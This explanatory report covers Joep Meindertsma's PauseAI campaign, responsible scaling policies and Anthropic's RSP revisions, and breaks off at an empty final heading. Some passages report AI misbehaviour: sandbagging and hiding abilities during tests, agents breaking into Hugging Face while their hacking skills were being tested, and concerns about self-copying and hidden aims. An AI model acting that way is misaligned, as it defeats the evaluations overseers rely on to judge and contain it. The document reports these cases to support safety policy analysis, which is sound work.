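# Joep Meindertsma on AI labs, responsible scaling policies and binding international regulation

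## Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI and the labs' safety policies

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants to halt the training of the most powerful general AI models until developers can build them safely. Smaller models, and those already in use, would stay legal. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Meindertsma said that the frontier labs are racing one another and releasing systems as fast as they can. These labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025), he argued that no company will stop on its own, and no single country will stop its companies, because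 whoever stopped would fall behind. He concluded that only an international agreement that binds everyone can end the race.

Since 2023, the largest AI labs have published policies that link the safeguards they promise to the dangerous abilities of their models. Anthropic called its version a responsible scaling policy (RSP), and the name now commonly covers similar policies at other companies. Meindertsma and the defenders of these policies disagree mainly about whether a company will keep its promises when doing so means losing ground to a rival.

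### From software to protest

Meindertsma's earlier work had little to do with AI. He co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in public decision-making, and became chief executive of Ontola.io, a Dutch software firm. He also worked on Atomic Data, a specification for modelling and exchanging data. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* first made him worry about AI, but he told Greenberg that for about seven years the subject seemed interesting but abstract, and somebody else's problem to fix. Around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, he came to believe a catastrophe could happen in his lifetime. He cried every few days for perhaps two months and compared the experience to accepting the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. He then put his job on hold to start the group, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

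PauseAI dates its first public action to 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Meindertsma remembers seven protesters, and remembers telling a journalist beforehand that they would stand where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was going to speak. The resulting Politico article, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), puts the number at five and describes the occasion as a Microsoft event on artificial intelligence. One placard read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." Meindertsma had told the journalist that this would probably be the first anti-AI protest in the world. It probably was not, since PauseAI's website lists protests outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

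By June 2023 PauseAI was lobbying the European Union (Khatsenkova, 2023, *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, Euronews). The group was still small when Meindertsma spoke to Greenberg. Its largest protest had drawn about 20 people, many of them software engineers, and journalists had stopped covering the later ones. He thought they were getting bored with the story, so the group was putting more effort into recruiting. In May 2024 it organised protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. In June 2025 it gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking its safety commitments. According to da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group spent less than $600,000 in total over three years, had a presence in more than 15 countries, and drew 300 people to its biggest London protest.

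Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI day to day. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French chapter, became chief executive around December 2025, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Meindertsma chairs the board of the Dutch foundation behind the group. The foundation dates from February 2024 and pays board members only their expenses, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Press reports and interviews from before Fournes took over call Meindertsma PauseAI's director or leader.

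PauseAI US has its own leadership, under Holly Elmore, and its own approach, and da Rui and Fournes say explicitly that they do not write on its behalf. Stop AI, which Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered alongside PauseAI, is also a separate group. It made national headlines in the United States when a member of its defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage.

### A pause with no end date

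Two months before the Brussels protest, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter also recommended regulation, independent audits and the tracking of large pools of computing power, but its main request was for the companies themselves to pause, which did not happen.

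Meindertsma wants a pause that is longer than the one the letter proposed and harder to end. He told Greenberg that PauseAI wants it to last "as long as we need to make sure AI is safe". Like the letter's pause, it would cover only the largest models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whose work helped found the field of AI safety, had similarly argued within days of the letter's publication that it should have asked for an indefinite halt.

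Meindertsma's position is least settled on what would end the pause. In the podcast, his condition was "provably safe" AI, meaning systems with a mathematical guarantee that they will not behave in very dangerous ways, such as escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Greenberg objected that a model that can find security holes in its owner's code can find them in anyone's code, and has no way to determine whose code it is reading. He asked how anyone could prove that such a model is safe. Meindertsma granted the point, saying he was not convinced that a provably safe system is possible and did not know exactly how to define one. He suggested leaving the standard to mathematicians and safety researchers, and added a political condition, agreement on who would own and control such a system.

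Taken literally, this could permanently ban larger models, because nobody may ever meet the standard. Greenberg raised a version of this objection on behalf of AI companies, which would have to wait in limbo with no clear criterion for release. Meindertsma accepted that the proposal was vague, but argued that a society can end a pause and cannot undo building a superhuman intelligence. His argument is a reason to stop before every detail is settled. It offers little guidance on when to resume, and he did not claim that it did.

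### How a responsible scaling policy works

The labs' policies start from the opposite default. METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an influential description of them in September 2023. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, such a policy specifies what level of AI capabilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely" with its current protective measures. It also specifies when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve.

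A hypothetical case, based on METR's example of biological weapons, shows the steps. A lab has trained a new model. The lab's policy sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards. Here the threshold is the ability to guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. The policy requires two safeguards. The first is that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with a weapon, either because the lab restricts and monitors use or because it has trained the model to refuse. The second is security strong enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run a copy without restrictions.

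The lab now runs its evaluations, which test whether the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose it does, and the staff then check the safeguards and find that the refusals work well but a capable group of thieves could steal the weights. Under METR's scheme, the lab must secure the weights as best it can and must not develop further models with this ability until its security is good enough. If the refusals had failed instead, the lab would have to stop everyone from using the model, including its own employees. The lab resumes work once the missing safeguard is in place.

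An RSP lets a lab continue until a test finds dangerous abilities, whereas Meindertsma wants the lab to stop until somebody can show that continuing is safe. METR argues that people with very different estimates of the risk can accept RSPs, because development halts if the dangerous abilities appear, and nobody has given up anything if they don't. METR acknowledges that this holds only if the tests are accurate enough. It warns that the science of such tests is very new and may not produce measures that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

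The two positions are close on the most dangerous AI abilities. METR says that some abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction or the ability to automate AI research, would need protections far beyond anything available today. For these, an RSP might commit the lab to an indefinite pause. Meindertsma drew nearly the same line in 2025, when he told Corporate Crime Reporter that PauseAI's main goal is to stop AI from becoming powerful enough to "meaningfully contribute to AI research". A lab with a strict policy and a campaigner for a treaty could therefore agree on where to stop but disagree about who should have the power to enforce it.

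METR also saw that a cautious lab might slow down while careless ones pressed ahead, and it suggested writing an exception into the policy. In some scenarios, a lab may keep going if it thinks its rivals' progress is unacceptably dangerous and it has tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work is no longer safe. This has some value because it makes the decision visible. But the exception also means that a lab can set aside its promise to stop in exactly the situation that worries Meindertsma, a race in which each developer speeds up because it expects the others to.

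METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It described RSPs as a first step that concerned labs could take by themselves and as practice for later rules, not as a replacement for law. It reworded this passage in October 2023, after readers worried that METR seemed to treat RSPs as a good substitute for regulation.

### Who holds the pen

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The three documents use different terms and cover different dangers, but they leave much the same powers with the company. It sets the thresholds and can change the policy's text. It also runs the evaluations, sometimes with outside testers it invites, and its leadership decides what the results require.

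METR called for accountability. It said outsiders should be able to check whether a lab follows its policy and to criticise it, and that a lab should not revise the policy in a rushed or opaque way. This is weaker than binding regulation, which is backed by law or treaty, includes checks and penalties, and cannot be revised by a company alone. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that under Anthropic's original pledge, if the company believed its tools had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Her remark appears in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. As the title indicates, the company has since changed the pledge.

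### Where his views are on record

The conversation with Greenberg is the fullest source for Meindertsma's own reasoning. The podcast came out on 25 April 2024, but Meindertsma describes the March 2023 letter as about nine months old, which suggests it was recorded around December 2023. When he talks about current models, he means GPT-4. The government measures he discusses are President Biden's executive order and the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

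By the Corporate Crime Reporter interview, a year and a half later, his emphasis had shifted. The published article doesn't mention mathematical guarantees, and he keeps returning to the danger of AI that improves itself. He also sounds less hopeful about the companies. In the podcast he had appealed by name to Altman and to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to support a pause. Now he said, "We cannot expect any individual company to pause voluntarily." The two statements are compatible, since an executive can support a rule for everyone while refusing to stop alone. The case for urgency rests partly on a 14 percent figure, which the article gives as AI researchers' average estimate of the chance that a superintelligent AI would lead to very bad outcomes such as human extinction. Meindertsma asks whether anyone would board a test flight if the engineers gave it those odds of crashing.

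Shorter pieces cover the early period. Otto Barten and Meindertsma argued for a pause in an opinion article for TIME. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about existential risks, and now sits on PauseAI's board. In a press statement PauseAI (2023) published before the Bletchley summit, Meindertsma said that "No company should be allowed to build a superintelligence" and pointed out that the average forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2055 to 2026 in three years. WIRED published an article on the group and its protests, and Meindertsma has appeared on several smaller podcasts.

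In October 2023, before a day of protests in seven countries, the forum post *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023) set out open questions about a pause. Meindertsma is apparently "joepio", but the post shifts between "we" and "I" without making clear who is speaking, so it is poor evidence of what he in particular believed. It does show that people close to the campaign had doubts about how a pause would work. The questions include what the criteria for ending a pause should be, and whether a pause that ends in an unplanned way might be worse than one with arbitrary criteria.

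PauseAI's published proposal details the treaty the organisation wants, and the group's policy plan for 2026 lists updating the proposal among its regular tasks. The most readily available statement of the current leadership's views is the essay by da Rui and Fournes, who call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better means of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. Meindertsma had told Greenberg much the same, saying he would advocate a better strategy if he saw one but had not yet heard of any.

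## Why he thinks the labs will not stop themselves

### Market pressure

Meindertsma assumes that the people who run the frontier labs understand the danger of what they are building. He told Greenberg in the Clearer Thinking interview that they race anyway under economic pressure, because each lab wants to be the best and the most profitable.

As his main example, he compares two launches. He said OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months and wrote an extensive safety report before releasing it. OpenAI spent the time on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave as they want. Google then launched its chatbot Bard with "no mention of safety at all", he said, because the company knew it was behind and had to hurry.

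Meindertsma and his co-author, Barten, had already made the comparison using a different Google product in their TIME article, which Barten's author page dates to 20 July 2023. They wrote that "a panicked Google" had released PaLM 2, a language model, a few months after GPT-4 without mentioning similar safety tests. This claim is narrower than the one in the podcast, since a company can talk about safety without describing tests like OpenAI's. Google may also have run such tests without mentioning them. The comparison is Meindertsma's own account of the launches, and "panicked" is his reading of Google's motives.

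Even on his account, competition did not stop OpenAI from waiting seven months. The example suggests that the pressure is worst for a lab that has fallen behind, while the leader can be somewhat cautious. This is not very reassuring, because the leader may stop being cautious once it loses its lead.

Greenberg offered a more charitable explanation for the frequent releases, which was that Altman may believe the way to reach safe AI is to build one version, fix what goes wrong and then build the next. Meindertsma doubted that this was the real reason. He recalled that Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, had warned publicly against rushing to integrate AI into everything, about a week before the company launched plugins for its chatbot. Leike's warning shows that people inside OpenAI disagreed about speed, though it doesn't show that Altman's reason was insincere.

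Meindertsma's other reply was that the steps are too big for the method to work. Training a frontier model costs so much that a lab has an incentive to make each one far larger than the last, "a large jump and not baby steps". The labs also struggle to predict what a new model can do, and it worried him that Altman had called such predictions a fun guessing game at the office. If a new model behaves very differently from its predecessor, fixing the old one's faults may teach the lab little about the new one's. Greenberg added that a lab that moves carefully can still push its rivals to be careless.

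Competition has had this effect in other industries. David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overly cautious next to competitors' vehicles.

### "Rather me than somebody else"

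Greenberg asked about the psychology of lab leaders who acknowledge the danger in public and keep building bigger models. Meindertsma said he could only speculate, but he guessed that Altman and Hassabis each think "rather me than somebody else" because each trusts his own character more than he trusts any other lab, and expects that someone worse would take over if he stepped aside. Meindertsma had some sympathy for this, and could understand taking some risk if the chance of a good outcome was large.

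The head of any AI lab can believe that they are the safest person for the job. If the heads of five labs all believe this, at least four of them are wrong, but all five have the same reason to carry on.

Meindertsma used Elon Musk as his example of someone who wants a pause but speeds up the race anyway. Musk had said he would definitely press a button to pause AI development if he had one. Since no such button existed, he founded an AI company and, in Meindertsma's words, made the race "a little bit more intense". Meindertsma said he understood this in a way, but wished people in Musk's position would push much harder for a pause.

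When Greenberg invited him to address Altman and Hassabis directly, he told them there was still time to slow the race down. He thought training the next large model would probably be safe, but that there was a growing chance it would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He said that whoever leads the organisation that builds it has "almost full responsibility" if it goes wrong, and he wanted to ask them how they could be sure a new model would be fine. He suspected they disagreed with him partly about whether a pause is feasible. A leader who thinks a pause is impossible will see refusing to build as a sacrifice that achieves nothing. But a pause is more feasible if the heads of the largest labs support it.

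PauseAI's British branch was still asking for that support in February 2026. Protesters in London marched from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's to demand that chief executives publicly back a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as the first step towards binding international regulation.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their request resembles Musk's remark about the button. They want everyone to be able to slow down, but they are not asking everyone to do so now.

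Meindertsma also objects that a small group of people is "deciding the fate of all of humanity" and nobody else has a say. This objection would hold even if every lab leader were wise and careful. In the TIME article, he and Barten extend it to alignment, the labs' main approach to safety, which means making an AI act according to human values. People disagree about values, they argue, and what Altman wants from a superintelligence may be completely different from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. A company that solved every technical problem would still have to decide whose wishes the system should follow.

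A better safety policy cannot meet this objection, because the company would still make the decisions. In the podcast, Meindertsma was more open to a proposal he attributed to the campaign group ControlAI, to give a single organisation the sole right to develop frontier models. He admitted that this organisation would hold huge power, but said he would rather have that power under democratic control than leave it with OpenAI or DeepMind. Although the TIME article calls democracy the best method so far for combining people's values, it expresses doubt that today's national political systems could control a superintelligence.

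### Why testing before release is not enough

Meindertsma thought it insufficient to let the labs compete but make them test each model before release. He understood President Biden's executive order to require such tests and called them a good thing, but he objected that they "still allow companies to create dangerous AIs".

A model that a lab decides not to release can still get out if someone leaks or steals its weights. Meindertsma pointed to Meta's Llama, whose weights had spread beyond the people Meta meant to have them. He had argued earlier in the conversation that even a brief leak of a model with strong hacking skills could do great damage. He estimated that a previously unknown security hole costs perhaps $100,000 to buy. If an AI could find one for a few cents, attackers could use it at once, while defenders would on average need a couple of weeks to repair their systems.

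Things can also go wrong inside the lab before any release. Meindertsma gave no example in the podcast, but there has been one since. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, the kind of test that is supposed to reveal danger before release. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the incident as an early case in which significant capabilities and loss of control multiplied the risk.

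Tests can also miss abilities. A model may fail at a dangerous task only because the testers have not found the right way to ask. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety, names proving that an ability is absent as one of the main difficulties of safety testing. Another is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real level. Janků likewise warns that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and he saw early signs of this in existing models.

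Finally, a test covers a model only as it is at the time, and people can add abilities later. Meindertsma said GPT-4 became much more powerful once it could use other software and had a long-term memory. Janků reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that such tools could give models dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, for as little as $200 according to CFG.

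Meindertsma attributed the last two problems to the way abilities combine. He asked listeners to picture a circular chart on which each ability is a spike. He said GPT-4's knowledge spike is probably much longer than an ordinary person's, and its reasoning spike may be shorter. He believed some shape would make an AI very dangerous, but he did not know what it looks like or how anyone could predict it. He therefore favoured a blunter rule that treats every model above a certain threshold as dangerous.

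Such a rule would also stop some harmless models, and he accepted that nobody should want to pause too early. But he thought the chance of creating a dangerous AI in the next training run was already above 1 percent, and that this was enough reason to stop. He offered no calculation for the figure. Several uneventful training runs would not refute it, because something with a 1 or 2 percent risk usually does not happen.

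PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* applies the same reasoning to four levels of regulation. Rules on how people use AI are the weakest because they depend on the good behaviour of possibly millions of users. Rules on release depend only on developers, who are far fewer, but still allow leaks and accidents in the lab. Rules on training prevent dangerous models from being created, provided developers obey them. Controls on hardware and algorithms also make those rules hard to break.

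Most of this criticism concerns rules about release, but a responsible scaling policy covers more than release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. A lab that keeps such a commitment addresses the danger of theft, because it must secure its weights whether or not it releases the model. It also partly addresses the danger of accidents, since it can restrict what its own staff do with a dangerous model and stop training a more dangerous one.

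Abilities that a lab's evaluations miss are harder to deal with, because the lab will carry on in good faith with safeguards that are too weak. It can reduce the risk by testing models with the best tools available and setting its thresholds low, but it cannot test them with tools that nobody has invented yet.

PauseAI has a version of this problem too. Its *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* proposes a worldwide halt when evaluations show that models are entering a danger zone, for example because they can copy themselves or build more powerful models. Governments that relied on a faulty test would be no safer than a company that did. The group's treaty proposal, PauseAI (2024), warns against relying fully on evaluations and also restricts training by model size, which would catch some large models whose abilities the tests had missed.

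The remaining weakness of an RSP is that a company can change it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic about the third version of the company's policy, states that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

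Meindertsma does not mention RSPs by name in the podcast, the published Corporate Crime Reporter article or the TIME article. The TIME article came out two months before Anthropic adopted the first RSP. He talks about evaluations and voluntary pauses in general, and his remarks about particular labs mostly concern OpenAI and Google. The TIME article names Anthropic as one of the labs relying on alignment. It also quotes Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, as saying he had met nobody at an AI lab who put the risk of the next generation of models "blowing up the planet" below 1 percent. Meindertsma may have said more elsewhere. He discussed recent AI policy with Sarah in an audio interview, *#5 Joep Meindertsma on founding PauseAI and strategies for communicating AI risk*. PauseAI has been blunter about individual companies, as in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, but the group's statements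 are not necessarily his.

### A game with two labs

In July 2025, Meindertsma told Corporate Crime Reporter that nobody could expect an individual company to pause voluntarily. PauseAI's proposal from the year before was slightly more cautious, stating that companies would not risk their competitive advantage by pausing "for a long time" unless others did the same. This wording allows for a short delay, such as the seven months he credited to OpenAI.

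A simple game shows why a lab might refuse to stop even if it would like everyone to stop. The game and its numbers are this report's illustration and do not come from Meindertsma or PauseAI. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a lab, given everything it cares about, including profit and the danger of a catastrophe. Lab A's number comes first.

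| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to pause, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, so it races. If it expects Lab B to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, so it still races. Lab B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither lab has to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen.

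A penalty above 1 that a lab is certain to pay if it races makes pausing the better choice whatever the other lab does. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, racing against a lab that has paused is worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 for pausing, and racing against a lab that also races is worth minus 0.5, which is less than the 0 for pausing. But if a lab that cares only about its average result expects to escape punishment nine times out of ten, the fine must be above 10 to have the same effect. Meindertsma told Greenberg that threatening companies with a fine would not be enough and that the training itself had to be hard to do, which is why he is interested in controlling chips.

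The conclusion changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lab that wins still faces a serious risk of losing control of what it builds. Each lab now does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, since pausing is worth 3 rather than 2 if the rival pauses, and racing is worth 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Pausing together is then stable without any penalty, as long as each lab thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause. The remaining problem is trust, which a promise to stop if the other side stops could solve.

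Campaigners have asked the labs for this kind of promise. In July 2026, Michael Trazzi announced a march on the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The organisers expected about 200 people from 13 groups. They wanted each chief executive to promise to halt work on stronger models if China and all the other large AI companies did the same.

The necessary trust is harder to build with more participants. Suppose there are five labs, and one that keeps racing spoils the pause for the rest. If a lab thinks each of its four rivals is 80 percent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four will do so is about 41 percent. That is below the 50 percent it needs, so it races.

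It is hard to tell from what lab leaders say whether racing alone is worth 4 or 2 to them. Musk's remark about the button fits both values, because stopping everyone at once raises his result from 1 to 3 in either case. It would be more revealing to know whether he would keep to a pause that his rivals were keeping. Some leaders may value the benefits of AI so highly that they would choose a race over a pause for everyone. A conditional promise would give them nothing they want, and only a larger penalty would stop them.

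A voluntary pause could survive even when racing alone is worth 4, if the labs choose again every month and each can see what the other did. Suppose both return to racing for good as soon as one cheats. The cheat gets 4 in the first month and 1 in every later month, instead of a steady 3. Keeping the pause is better for a lab that values each month more than a third as much as the month before. But the threat of retaliation works only if there is a next month in which to carry it out. Meindertsma believes that building a superhuman intelligence is irreversible, and a lab that expects a short lead to decide the race has little reason to fear what its rival will do afterwards.

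## The case for voluntary policies and how they have held up

In late 2023, three people who had helped develop or promote responsible scaling policies (RSPs) defended them against calls for an immediate pause. All three thought AI could cause a catastrophe. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, said that a well-enforced worldwide pause would be safer than what they were proposing. They argued for RSPs because they thought labs and governments might actually adopt them.

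### Pauses with conditions

Evan Hubinger, who disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what would end it, and should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. He said that someone who has no such condition wants a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic at the time. This argument applies to the weakest part of Meindertsma's position, since he told Greenberg he did not know exactly how to define the "provably safe" AI that would end his pause.

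Hubinger hoped that labs would first promise to stop scaling when a model showed certain dangerous abilities. While models were still fairly weak, testers would only need to show that a model could not take over even if it tried, which he thought they could do reliably if they were careful. Showing that a capable model would not try is much harder. Nobody knew what evidence would be enough, so he wanted the policies to leave that requirement explicitly blank until somebody did. In the meantime, governments would turn the labs' policies into law. By the time a model might be able to take over, its developer would have to understand its inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims, or stop scaling until it did.

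At the most dangerous level, this is close to what Meindertsma wants, because a lab that cannot fill in the blank cannot continue. But Hubinger would let the labs continue until they reached that level.

He also thought that labs would find such promises easy to make early. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, so a lab that signs up gives up possible future gains but keeps its current revenue. But the sacrifice, small in 2023, grows each year as those models get closer, and the lab has more and more reason to want to get out of the promise. Hubinger's plan needed governments to act before that happened.

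Christiano did not work for Anthropic, but he had a stake in the idea, since METR credits him with much of the intellectual content of RSPs. He estimated that a very good policy, carried out effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of danger to appear before any catastrophe, so that a lab with realistic requirements would either manage the risk or stop. He also thought a published policy would give outsiders something definite to criticise. He did not think such policies made the labs safe, and he found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible". Meindertsma wanted the labs to stop at about that level of risk.

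Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if AI arrived soon and on something like the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on chips as well as training. Most people did not share them. Some thought the risks were far-fetched, some expected the labs to solve the problems in time, and some worried more about other countries getting ahead. He thought all of them could accept a rule to stop if particular dangers appeared, but that a campaign for a full pause might produce only a partial one that made matters worse. He cared more about getting people to agree that some conditions would justify a pause than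 about the exact conditions, which they could revise later.

### A first step or a substitute

None of these defenders thought promises would be enough. METR had said so in its original description. Christiano's reasons were that some developers would never adopt a policy, that those that did would probably lack adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves. So they agreed with Meindertsma that the labs need binding rules. They disagreed with other critics about whether voluntary policies make such rules more likely or give governments an excuse not to write them.

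Christiano said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder, but he expected lawmakers to find it easier to build on something companies already did. Hubinger added that governments are good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry has accepted a standard.

Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards, objected that RSPs set no limit on the probability of a catastrophe and that labs would use them to persuade lawmakers to accept a weak framework. He said that METR's exception for labs with reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause", effectively voided the commitments, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. One writer who replied to Hubinger came even closer to Meindertsma's argument, pointing out that a company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure to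 end the pause as it faced not to start one.

Frameworks like Anthropic's have since served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. This counts against the fear that voluntary policies would keep governments from regulating at all. It is harder to know whether lawmakers would have written stricter rules without the labs' policies to copy. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was still asking American legislators for the most important part of Hubinger's plan, a legal bar on training models without adequate safeguards.

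### What Anthropic promised and what it promises now

Christiano said he particularly valued several parts of Anthropic's first policy, including a concrete set of test results that would trigger stronger safeguards and a requirement that the company define its next level of safeguards, and the tests for it, before scaling past the current one. Anthropic had dropped both by the spring of 2025. The policy's published changelog shows that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, on the grounds that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests ahead of time, saying that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels.

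Anthropic seems to have made these revisions because it found its first draft hard to apply. It did not mention competitors when explaining them, and they are weak evidence for Meindertsma's theory that market pressure weakens safety promises. They do support a reservation Christiano had in 2023 about the company's board approving changes to the policy. He would have preferred effective independent oversight.

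The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its old policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Until then, according to GovAI's summary, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

| | Before version 3 | Under version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards fall behind** | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | Anthropic commits to a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
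| **Standard the company sets itself** | Keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other labs do | Carry out its own safety plan; the stricter standard is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| **Safeguards for future models** | Lists of required controls for each safety level | A strong argument that the risk is contained |

The stricter standard in the table consists of Anthropic's own recommendations, but the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. That could make the world more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

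This is very nearly Meindertsma's account of the race, given by one of the labs competing in it, and it has the same structure as the game with two labs. The introduction to the policy does not list the lack of regulation as a separate reason, but the argument depends on it. If an outside body held every developer to the same standard, no lab would have to fear that pausing would give the lead to a more careless one. Anthropic wrote that this kind of third-party oversight was probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

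Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, arguing that the company had always reserved the right to make such a change. The record from 2023 supports him. Even Campos, while attacking the white knight clause, noted that Anthropic had included a weaker version of it. On this reading the company broke no promise, and people who thought it would simply stop, such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, had overestimated what it promised. But the defence also implies that the old commitment was never going to hold against a determined rival, which is the situation it was needed for.

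Anthropic replaced it with some conditional promises, set out in the appendix on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may drop this requirement once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard and delay until it does. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

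The company has promised to be careful when it is well ahead of its competitors or when they are all careful too, but it has made no firm promise for a close race against a lab that is not careful. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in situations the appendix does not cover. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company at the time.

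METR's original exception required a lab to be open about carrying on unsafely, and Anthropic's current policy keeps part of that requirement. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and defends its own work by pointing to its rivals, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that defence plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and the published version leaves out information readers would need to judge it.

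Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as giving the trust the power to request an outside review. Others changed the threshold for a highly capable model. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic had specified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledged that this had proved hard to define. Its reasoning may well be right, but the threshold determines when the promises about competitors apply, and the company changed it while its models were getting closer to it.

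Meindertsma made his prediction about voluntary pauses seven months before version 3. The revision supports his explanation better than it supports the prediction. A company founded partly to show that careful development was possible gave up its most important promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. But it also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the episode does not show a lab finding its safeguards too weak and continuing development anyway. The evidence also comes from a single company, which has been unusually open about its reasons.

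### A delay of six weeks

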